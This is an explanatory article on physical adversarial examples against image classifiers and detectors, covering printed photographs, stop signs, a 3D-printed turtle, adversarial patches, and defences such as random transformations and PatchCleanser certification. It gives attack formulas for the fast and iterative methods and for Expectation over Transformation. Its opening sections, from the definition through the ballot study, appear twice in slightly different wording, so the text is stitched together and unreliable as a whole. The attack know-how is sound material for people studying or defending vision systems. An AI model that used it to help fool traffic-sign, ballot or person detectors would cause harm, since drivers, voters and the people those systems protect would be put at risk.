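# Physical-world adversarial examples: printed images, eyeglasses, stop signs, 3D-printed objects and patches

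## What is a physical adversarial example, and does it survive a camera?

A physical-world adversarial example is a printed image, object or sticker designed so that a neural network misclassifies it through a camera, while a person would still recognise it correctly. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount the digital finding behind the idea in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Researchers had discovered that image-recognition networks make gross mistakes when someone alters a digital picture by amounts too small to notice. In the best-known case, a network correctly classified a picture of a panda, but after an invisible change it classified the picture as a gibbon with high confidence.

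It was unclear whether adversarial examples mattered outside the computer. Most attackers cannot edit the images that a car or a security camera records, but they can change what is in front of the camera. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tried this with photographed printouts, eyeglass frames, stop signs, a 3D-printed turtle and a printed patch. The printouts came first and are the simplest case.

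### How a small change flips a label

A classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole image. Its input is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Inception v3, the classifier in most of the experiments below, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. It passes these through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training, and produces a probability for every possible label. The most probable label is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the five most probable.

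Training relies on a loss function, $J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ of image $X$ a low probability. A computer can calculate how much the loss would rise or fall if any one of the image's 268,203 numbers increased slightly. The gradient, $\nabla_X J$, is the full list of these changes. In training, engineers use gradients to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

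Some invented numbers show why tiny changes are enough. Suppose that moving any single value by one level shifts the cost by only 0.00001, upward for some values and downward for others. An attacker who moves every value by two levels, each in its harmful direction, gets the sum of all these effects: 268,203 × 2 × 0.00001, or about 5.4. Because the cost is a logarithm, a rise of 5.4 takes the probability of the true label from 90% to about 0.4%. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing, since its helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel. (Real networks are not this linear, so the sum is only a rough guide, and a worse one for larger steps.)

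The change made to the image is called the perturbation. Computing it this way requires full access to the model's structure and weights, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attack targets a model whose internals the attacker cannot see. Such attacks are often possible because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example designed on one model frequently fools another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

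There were good reasons to expect a camera to destroy these perturbations. Inks cannot match every colour on a screen, a hand-held phone sits at a slight angle, room light shifts the brightness, and the lens blurs neighbouring dots together. *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) measured the damage by printing 30 images and photographing them from the front. After one round, the mean squared error was about 1,789, a typical error of roughly 42 levels per value. The perturbations in the first photograph experiment changed no value by more than 16. Photographs also vary when the scene stays the same. In laboratory tests for *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), cameras photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds, and in one comparison about 72% of pixels differed between shots.

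### Three ways to compute the perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They computed perturbations by three methods, none of which could change any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$ on the 0 to 255 scale. They kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or below for the photographs, because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

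The fast method takes a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$. The attack requires one gradient computation.

The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X^{adv}_0 = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X^{adv}_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_N, y_{true}))\}$$

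Here $\alpha$ is 1, so each step changes a value by one level, and clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. At $\epsilon = 16$ the procedure runs for 20 steps.

Both of these are untargeted, and on ImageNet, a collection with many closely related labels, they can produce dull errors such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class method is targeted. It picks the label $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least probable for the image and steps towards it, which means lowering the cost of that label:

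$$X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X^{adv}_N - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_N, y_{LL}))\}$$

As long as the images stay inside the computer, this last method is the most destructive of the three at small limits.

### The photograph experiment

For each method and each value of $\epsilon$, Kurakin and his co-authors took 102 randomly chosen images and printed the clean and altered versions side by side on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight on, and did nothing to help the perturbations survive. QR codes in the corners let a program find the page in the photograph, straighten it and crop out each picture. They discarded any photo in which the program missed a corner, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

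Many adversarial images still worked after being photographed. With the fast method at $\epsilon = 16$, Inception v3 correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. It therefore mislabelled about two thirds of the adversarial images, though it would have got about a fifth wrong without any attack.

| Method, $\epsilon = 16$ | Top-1 accuracy, altered images on file | Top-1 accuracy, photos of altered images | Top-1 accuracy, photos of clean images | Destruction rate (top-1) |
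|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the destruction rate, a measure introduced by Kurakin and colleagues. It is the share of successful digital adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation, here printing and photographing. An example counts as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. If an attacker starts with 64 successful examples and the network classifies 8 of them correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 8/64, or 12.5%. That matches the reported figure for the fast method, but the published accuracies imply only about fifty successes, so a difference of two or three images would move the rate by several points.

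The gap between destruction rates of 12.5% and 72.2% is large. Photographing the prints reversed the ranking of the methods, and the attack that had left the classifier with almost no correct answers on the digital files became the weakest on paper. Kurakin attributes this to the iterative methods finding subtler perturbations, which depend on exact relations between pixel values that printing disturbs. The fast method is cruder and pushes nearly every value to the limit, whereas the iterative methods often stop short of it. Weaker perturbations from the fast method survived less often, with a destruction rate of 61.1% at $\epsilon = 2$.

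To find out which part of the process destroyed the adversarial examples, the same team applied simple distortions to 1,000 digital images. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more of the examples made by iterative methods, with rates that could reach 80% to 90%. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation of this weakness in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*. They argue that networks rely partly on features that predict the label well but break under slight disturbance and vary from model to model, and that standard small perturbations manipulate only those features. Their own attack instead blends in sturdier features of another class, such as its recognisable shapes.

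An attacker with access to the model can check each image before printing and keep only the ones that work best, so the team repeated the experiment with 102 prefiltered images. The network had to classify each clean version correctly and misclassify each altered version with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate at $\epsilon = 16$ fell to 5.1% for the fast method but unexpectedly rose for the iterative methods, from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic version and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class version. High confidence before printing was apparently a sign of finely tuned changes that are lost when the print is photographed.

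All of this was white-box, but the team also gave a black-box demonstration. They held printed pictures in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an image-recognition app built on a different model. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered ones. They published no success rate, so the demonstration shows that transfer through a camera can happen, but not how often.

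### Designing for the printer

Kurakin's team called their numbers a lower bound because they expected an attacker who accounted for the printer and camera to do better. Jan's group found that targeted attacks, which are harder, require accounting for them. They tested 102 images, aiming for the least likely label with $\epsilon = 30$, nearly twice Kurakin's limit. The plain iterative attack succeeded on every digital image but failed on every photograph. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the technique from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), designs a pattern for its average effect over many random viewpoints and distortions. It reached the chosen label on 78% of the images.

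Jan and colleagues raised this success rate to 91% by adding a learned model of the printer and camera. They printed and photographed 200 images, then trained a second network to predict what any digital picture would look like after being printed and photographed. The attack uses EOT to add the perturbation to that predicted picture. This works because a first pass through printer and camera removes much more detail than later passes do, and the predicted picture has already lost that detail. The same adversarial images were classified as the chosen label in 90% of cases with a different phone and in 97% when the researchers reprinted them on a different printer, but in only 35% to 54% with three other classifiers. The attack is also somewhat easier to notice, because the attacker prints a slightly degraded copy of the picture with a stronger perturbation than the faint one otherwise added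 to the original.

*Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to attack a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. This classifier is hard to fool because printing the altered page adds the printer's traces again. The attack still worked after printing only when EOT included a simulated print-and-scan step.

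In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) show what happens without such a step. They altered the empty bubbles on a ballot so that a classifier would read them as filled, and tested six models, none of them from a real vote-counting machine. In the digital images, a perturbation limit of 16 made every model misread all 500 altered bubbles. After the ballots were laser-printed and scanned at flatbed quality, the results varied by model. The simplest, a linear classifier, still misread every bubble, and one vision transformer misread 86%, but two other networks read them all correctly. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which obscured much of the signal even without any change in camera position or lighting.

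## What is a physical adversarial example, and does it survive a camera?

A physical-world adversarial example is a printed image, object or sticker designed to make a neural network misread it through a camera, while a person would still read it correctly. The idea grew out of the discovery, recounted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), that image-recognition networks make gross mistakes when someone alters a digital picture by amounts too small to notice. In the best-known case, a network correctly recognised a panda, but after an invisible change to the picture it became highly confident that the animal was a gibbon.

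It was unclear whether adversarial examples mattered outside the computer. Most attackers cannot edit the digital images that a car or security camera processes, but they can change the objects in front of the camera. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tried this with photographed printouts, which are the simplest case, and with eyeglass frames, stop signs, a 3D-printed turtle and a printed patch.

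### How a small change flips a label

A classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole image. Its input is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Inception v3, the classifier in several of the experiments below, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. It passes these through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training, and produces a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five most probable.

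Training relies on a cost function, $J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$, which is large when the network gives the true label $y$ of image $X$ a low probability. A computer can calculate the gradient, $\nabla_X J$, which lists how quickly the cost would rise or fall if each of the image's 268,203 numbers increased slightly. Engineers train a network by using gradients to adjust its weights and lower the cost, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image so that the cost rises.

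Some invented numbers show why tiny changes are enough. Suppose that moving any single value by one level shifts the cost by only 0.00001, upward for some values and downward for others. An attacker who moves every value by two levels, each in its harmful direction, gets the sum of all these effects: 268,203 × 2 × 0.00001, or about 5.4. Because the cost is a logarithm, a rise of 5.4 takes the probability of the true label from 90% to about 0.4%. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing, since its helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel. (Real networks are not this linear, so the sum is only a rough guide, and a worse one for larger steps.)

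The change made to the image is called the perturbation. Computing it this way requires full access to the model's structure and weights, so this is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals but can often still succeed, because an adversarial example designed on one model frequently fools another. This is called transfer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

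There were good reasons to expect a camera to undo these perturbations. Inks cannot match every colour on a screen, a hand-held phone sits at a slight angle, room light shifts the brightness, and the lens blurs neighbouring dots together. *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) measured the damage by printing 30 images and photographing them from the front. The mean squared error after one round was about 1,789, or a typical error of about 42 levels per pixel value, whereas the perturbations in the first photograph experiment changed no value by more than 16. Even photographs of the same scene vary. In laboratory tests for *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), cameras photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds, and in one comparison about 72% of pixels differed between shots.

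### Three ways to compute the perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They computed perturbations by three methods, each limited to changing any pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ on the 0 to 255 scale. They kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or below for the photographs, because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

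The fast method takes a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$. The attack requires one gradient computation.

The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X^{adv}_0 = X, \qquad X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X^{adv}_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_N, y_{true}))\}$$

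Here $\alpha$ is 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one level. Clipping then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. At $\epsilon = 16$, the procedure runs for 20 steps.

Both of these are untargeted, and on ImageNet, a collection with many closely related labels, they can produce dull errors such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class method is targeted. It picks the label $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability and steps towards it, which means lowering the cost of that label:

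$$X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X^{adv}_N - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_N, y_{LL}))\}$$

As long as the images stay inside the computer, this last method is the most destructive of the three at $\epsilon = 16$.

### The photograph experiment

For each method and each value of $\epsilon$, the team printed clean and altered versions of 102 randomly chosen images on an office printer. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. A program used QR codes in the corners to find the page in the photograph, straighten it and crop out each picture. If the program missed a corner, they discarded the photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive printing and photography, unlike the researchers who printed adversarial eyeglass frames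 in the same year.

Many adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being photographed. With the fast method at $\epsilon = 16$, Inception v3 correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. It therefore got nearly two thirds of the adversarial images wrong, though it would have got about a fifth wrong without any attack.

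| Method, $\epsilon = 16$ | Top-1 accuracy, altered images on file | Top-1 accuracy, photos of altered images | Top-1 accuracy, photos of clean images | Destruction rate (top-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the destruction rate, a measure that Kurakin and colleagues introduced. It is the share of successful digital adversarial examples that stop working after a transformation, here printing and photographing. An example counts as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. If an attacker starts with 64 successes and the network classifies 8 of them correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 8/64, or 12.5%. That matches the reported figure for the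 fast method, but the published accuracies imply that the real test had only roughly fifty successes, so two or three images either way would move the rate by several points.

The gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too wide for that kind of accident. The ranking of the methods reverses once a camera is involved, and the attack that left the classifier with almost no correct answers on the digital files became the weakest on paper. The team attributes this to the iterative methods' subtler perturbations, which depend on exact relations between pixel values that printing disturbs. The fast method is cruder and changes nearly every value by the maximum allowed, whereas the iterative methods sometimes change values by less. Weaker perturbations from the fast method were also destroyed more often, at a rate of 61.1% for $\epsilon = 2$.

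To find out which part of the process did the damage, the same team applied simple distortions to 1,000 image files. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more of the examples made by iterative methods, in some cases 80% to 90%. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*. They argue that networks rely partly on features that predict the label well but break under slight disturbance and vary from model to model, and that standard small perturbations manipulate only those features. Their own attack instead blends in sturdier features of another class.

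Selecting the most effective images before printing helped the fast method but, unexpectedly, hurt the iterative ones. An attacker with access to the model can make this selection, so the team repeated the experiment with 102 prefiltered images. The network had to classify each clean version correctly and each altered version incorrectly, with at least 80% confidence. The fast method's destruction rate at $\epsilon = 16$ fell to 5.1%. The rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. For the iterative methods, high confidence before printing was apparently a sign of finely tuned changes that are lost in a photograph.

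These experiments were all white-box. For a black-box demonstration, the team held printed pictures in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an image-recognition app built on a different model. The app recognised a clean picture of a washer and mislabelled the altered ones. The team published no success rate, so the demonstration shows that transfer through a camera can happen, but not how often.

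### Designing for the printer

The team argued that the 2016 numbers were a lower bound, because an attacker who took the camera into account would do better. Jan and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which are harder, largely require taking the camera into account. On 102 images, they aimed for the least likely label with $\epsilon = 30$, nearly twice the earlier limit. The plain iterative attack succeeded on every digital image but never in a photograph. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) reached the chosen label in 78% of cases. This technique, from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), designs a pattern for its average effect over many random viewpoints and distortions.

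Adding a learned model of the printer and camera raised this to 91%. The researchers printed and photographed 200 other images, then trained a second network to predict what any digital picture would look like after being printed and photographed. The attack starts from that prediction and adds the perturbation to it with EOT. They reasoned that the first pass through printer and camera removes much more detail than later passes, so a picture that has already lost that detail will lose less when it is printed and photographed. The same adversarial images reached the chosen label 90% of the time with a different phone and 97% with a different printer, but only 35% to 54% of the time on three other classifiers. The change is somewhat easier to notice with this method, because the attacker prints a slightly degraded copy of the picture with a stronger perturbation instead of the original with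 a faint one.

More recent work still uses this approach. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. This classifier is hard to fool because printing the altered page adds the printer's traces again. The attack survived printing only when they included a simulated print-and-scan step in EOT.

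Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, altered the empty bubbles on a voting paper so that a classifier would read them as filled, but didn't account for the printer when calculating the changes. They tested six models, none of them from a real vote-counting machine. With a limit of 16, every model misread all 500 altered bubbles when given the digital files. After the bubbles had been printed on a laser printer and scanned with a document scanner, the results varied by model. The simplest, a linear classifier, still misread all of them, though it also misread 15% of the unaltered bubbles. One vision transformer misread 86%, two other networks misread none, and the remaining two misread 4% and 16%. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which obscured much of the signal even without any change in camera position or lighting.

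### The objection from distance

A car views a road sign from a range of distances as it approaches. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this alone defeats the attack, because a perturbation that works at one distance fails at others. Optics supports their argument, since from further away each camera pixel covers more of the surface and records only an average. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) calculated this effect for a decal seen from the air in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. If a pattern has 256 cells across 2 metres and one image pixel spans 5.6 centimetres, about seven cells fall across each pixel, and the sensor averages the fine texture away.

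Lu's group attacked YOLO, a detector, which is a model that draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. They altered photographs of 100 stop signs with $\epsilon = 51$, far above the usual limit, so that failures couldn't be blamed on a weak attack. They then photographed the printouts from two distances. For the iterative method, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

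The detector found almost as many of the altered signs at 1.5 metres (27%) as at 0.5 metres (29%), but the share of clean signs it found fell from 65% to 28%. The published rates fit counts of 21 out of 65 signs and 24 out of 28, so the comparison seems to include only signs whose clean version the detector found at that distance. This is a sensible way to count, and it suggests that the perturbation had little effect at 1.5 metres. But the 28 signs left were presumably the clearest of the hundred, and the clearest signs may be the hardest to hide at any distance.

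The researchers also used small signs, printed on A4 paper. By their own scaling argument, viewing such a sheet from 1.5 metres is like viewing a real sign from roughly 3 to 5 metres, much closer than the point where a driver would start to brake. In one condition, using fast-method perturbations designed against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell with distance instead of rising, from 70% to 22%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser pattern that the classifier attack produces, which is more visible from farther away. The rate at 1.5 metres appears to rest on nine signs, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the fact that distance removes fine texture before it affects coarse texture.

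Their road test was closer to real driving. They fixed poster-sized altered signs to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest of that approach. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would stop. This is decent evidence against the attacks they tried, but unlike EOT, none of those attacks allowed for a moving camera. They left open whether anyone could construct examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions".

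## How can one pattern work from many viewpoints or in any scene, and what stops it?

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT) to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles.

### Averaging over viewpoints

An ordinary targeted attack starts from an image $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that makes the target label $y_t$ as probable as possible:

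$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon$$

The constraint keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original, but no term in the formula measures whether $x'$ still works after someone tilts it or dims the light.

EOT adds a transformation $t$, which stands for everything that happens between the attacker's pattern and the numbers that reach the classifier. One transformation might turn the image by ten degrees, darken it slightly and add noise. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and maximises the average result over all of them:

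$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right]$$

Suppose there are two equally likely viewpoints. Pattern A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the first viewpoint and 0.01 from the second. Pattern B gives it 0.6 from both. The mean log-probability is about −2.31 for A and −0.51 for B, so EOT selects B. This is what the attacker wants, because a label with a probability of 0.6 is the classifier's top answer, so B works from both viewpoints while A works from only one. The logarithm penalises a near-total failure at one viewpoint much more than it rewards near-certainty at another.

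The attacker also wants the object to look normal. EOT therefore subtracts a penalty for visible colour change:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

LAB represents colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to people. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for visible changes. The penalty compares the transformed versions because a viewer would see those.

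Nobody can calculate this average exactly when the possible transformations are endless, so the program estimates it. At each step it draws a handful of random transformations, computes the gradient for each and takes the mean:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \left[\log P(y_t \mid t_i(x')) - \lambda \, \|\mathrm{LAB}(t_i(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t_i(x))\|_2\right]$$

It then moves $x'$ a little in the direction of $g$, clips colour values to the possible range and draws new transformations. Over many steps, changes that help from most angles accumulate, while those that help from one angle and hurt from the others tend to cancel out.

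### The turtle and the baseball

With a solid object, the attacker keeps the shape and alters the texture, the flat image that wraps around the surface. The transformation is now the rendering of the object as a picture. This is easy to differentiate for a fixed pose and fixed lighting, because each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The picture is therefore $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, $M$ records where each part of the texture lands, and $b$ is the background. The program gets the texture's gradient by multiplying the picture's gradient by the transpose of $M$. Recomputing $M$ and $b$ for every new pose is slow, so the team used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

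For the printed objects, they also modelled the light, the camera and the colour errors of the 3D printer:

| What varied | Range (colour values run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0, in the simulation's units |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | Up to 0.05 either way |
| Background | Solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness | Multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
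| Each colour channel separately | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
| Camera noise | Standard deviation up to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues ran their first tests in simulation, on Inception v3. They altered 1,000 flat images, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tried each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They then made 200 simulated objects from ten 3D models, with 20 random targets for each model. Over random poses, the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, but the rate was much lower for a long tail of objects.

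Researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial patterns and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, another wrong class in 16% and correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, another wrong class in 31% and correctly in 10%. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

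This result is impressive, but it comes from testing two objects on one classifier with white-box access. The researchers chose the viewpoints by hand as they walked around the objects, so the 100 photographs are not a random sample. The modelled camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, whereas the distance tripled in the stop-sign test that had cast doubt on physical attacks. The turtle is therefore strong evidence about rotation and lighting but much weaker evidence about distance. An attacker can widen the range of modelled conditions, but this generally requires a larger perturbation, and EOT does not guarantee success outside that range.

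### A patch for any scene

The turtle's designers knew which object they were disguising. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that requirement, and they also stopped trying to hide the change. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that changes a model's answer when someone places it in a scene, whatever else the scene contains. Their objective is EOT with two more things to average over:

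$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here $A$ applies a rotation and scaling $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes it over the image $x$ at location $l$. Because $x$ and $l$ vary throughout training, the patch cannot depend on a particular background or position. The basic version has no penalty for visibility, so the patch can use any colours.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and measured how often the five gave the target label, "toaster". For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the models and tried it on the fifth. They pasted each patch digitally at random positions in 400 test images, and repeated this for a range of patch sizes. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, did far worse than the patches, so the classifiers were responding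 to more than the presence of a toaster. But to work reliably, a patch had to cover a much larger area than an untargeted change tailored to a single image, which can succeed by altering 0.1% of the pixels.

In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch had been trained on five models, including VGG16, so this was a white-box attack. The researchers gave no success rate for printed patches. The patch was less effective against a third-party phone app, Demitasse, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers suggested that this was perhaps because they hadn't restricted the patch to colours a printer reproduces well, as the designers of the adversarial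 eyeglass frames had.

"Adversarial Patch" proposes that the attack works because a classifier must name one thing even when a photograph shows several, so it learns during training to pick out the most salient item. On this account, the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. This is plausible and consistent with the toaster control, but the control doesn't show that the network ranks items in this way. The paper also predicts from this explanation that a detector, which labels every object separately, would call the patch a toaster and still find everything else, but the prediction was not tested.

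### Random changes as a defence

A defender might resize, shift or blur each image at random before classifying it. This works against perturbations that depend on exact pixel values, but poorly against EOT, because the attacker can add the same random changes to $T$. The attacker doesn't know which change the defender will draw for a given image, but the pattern only has to work for most of them. The defender also can't make the changes too extreme. Replacing every pixel with a random value would stop any attack, but the classifier would no longer recognise anything.

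Athalye and colleagues concluded that such defences "are not secure", and they report that a 2018 follow-up by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to break several published ones. Researchers still propose defences of this kind, such as *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which applies randomised transformations to selected pieces of the image.

Some evidence suggests that randomness makes the attacker's job harder. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide people from detectors. It measured average precision, which is 100% when a detector finds everyone and raises no false alarms. The patches cut the average over 11 detectors to 30.7%, and the best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%. However, these patches were designed to fool only the detectors. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in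 mind, could "substantially bypass existing defenses", although complex or randomised defences held up relatively well.

Many of the other defences look for a suspicious region and erase it, so attackers have an incentive to make their patches less suspicious. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) got past several such defences with patches that people can barely see. The tests in *SpaNN* (2025) suggest that avoiding detection weakens the attack. A patch designed to evade one method of spotting patches also evaded others, but it became less effective at fooling the object detector.

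### Two rounds of masking

A certified defence uses a proof to guarantee the right answer on some images against every possible patch up to a given size, including any that EOT could produce. The standard example is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranked as the state of the art.

PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's label changes. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a square patch of 32 by 32, which is 2% of the area, it uses 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels. They are arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. In the first round, the classifier labels the image 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label.

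If the answers disagree, the defence runs a second round. For each minority answer, it keeps the mask that produced it and adds every mask in the set in turn. If the answer stays the same throughout, the defence returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the defence returns the majority answer from the first round.

The guarantee covers any image that the classifier labels correctly, without a patch, under every pair of masks. Counting single masks, there are 666 combinations to check. When a patch is added, a wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right label. A wrong minority label fails the second round for the same reason, since one of the second masks hides the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. The mask that hides the patch leaves a clean image that the classifier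 labels correctly under any second mask, so the defence returns the right label before it would fall back on the majority.

Using a vision transformer, a common type of image network, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. This figure is a minimum, as some of the remaining images may also be safe. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. Its larger drawback is computing time, at about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3%.

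The defender also has to guess how many patches the attacker will use, and their shape and size. On a sample of 500 images, the certified share fell from 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% for any rectangle of that area, and to 45.8% for two 1% squares. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) objects that masking defences "usually impractically need the patch shape and size". Masking also fails against the turtle, whose altered texture covers the whole object, because a mask large enough to hide the perturbation would hide the turtle too.

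### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure for a 2% patch on ImageNet, 75.5%. Its defence needs only one round of masking, in which $k$ different masks cover each possible patch position. If the predicted labels differ and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

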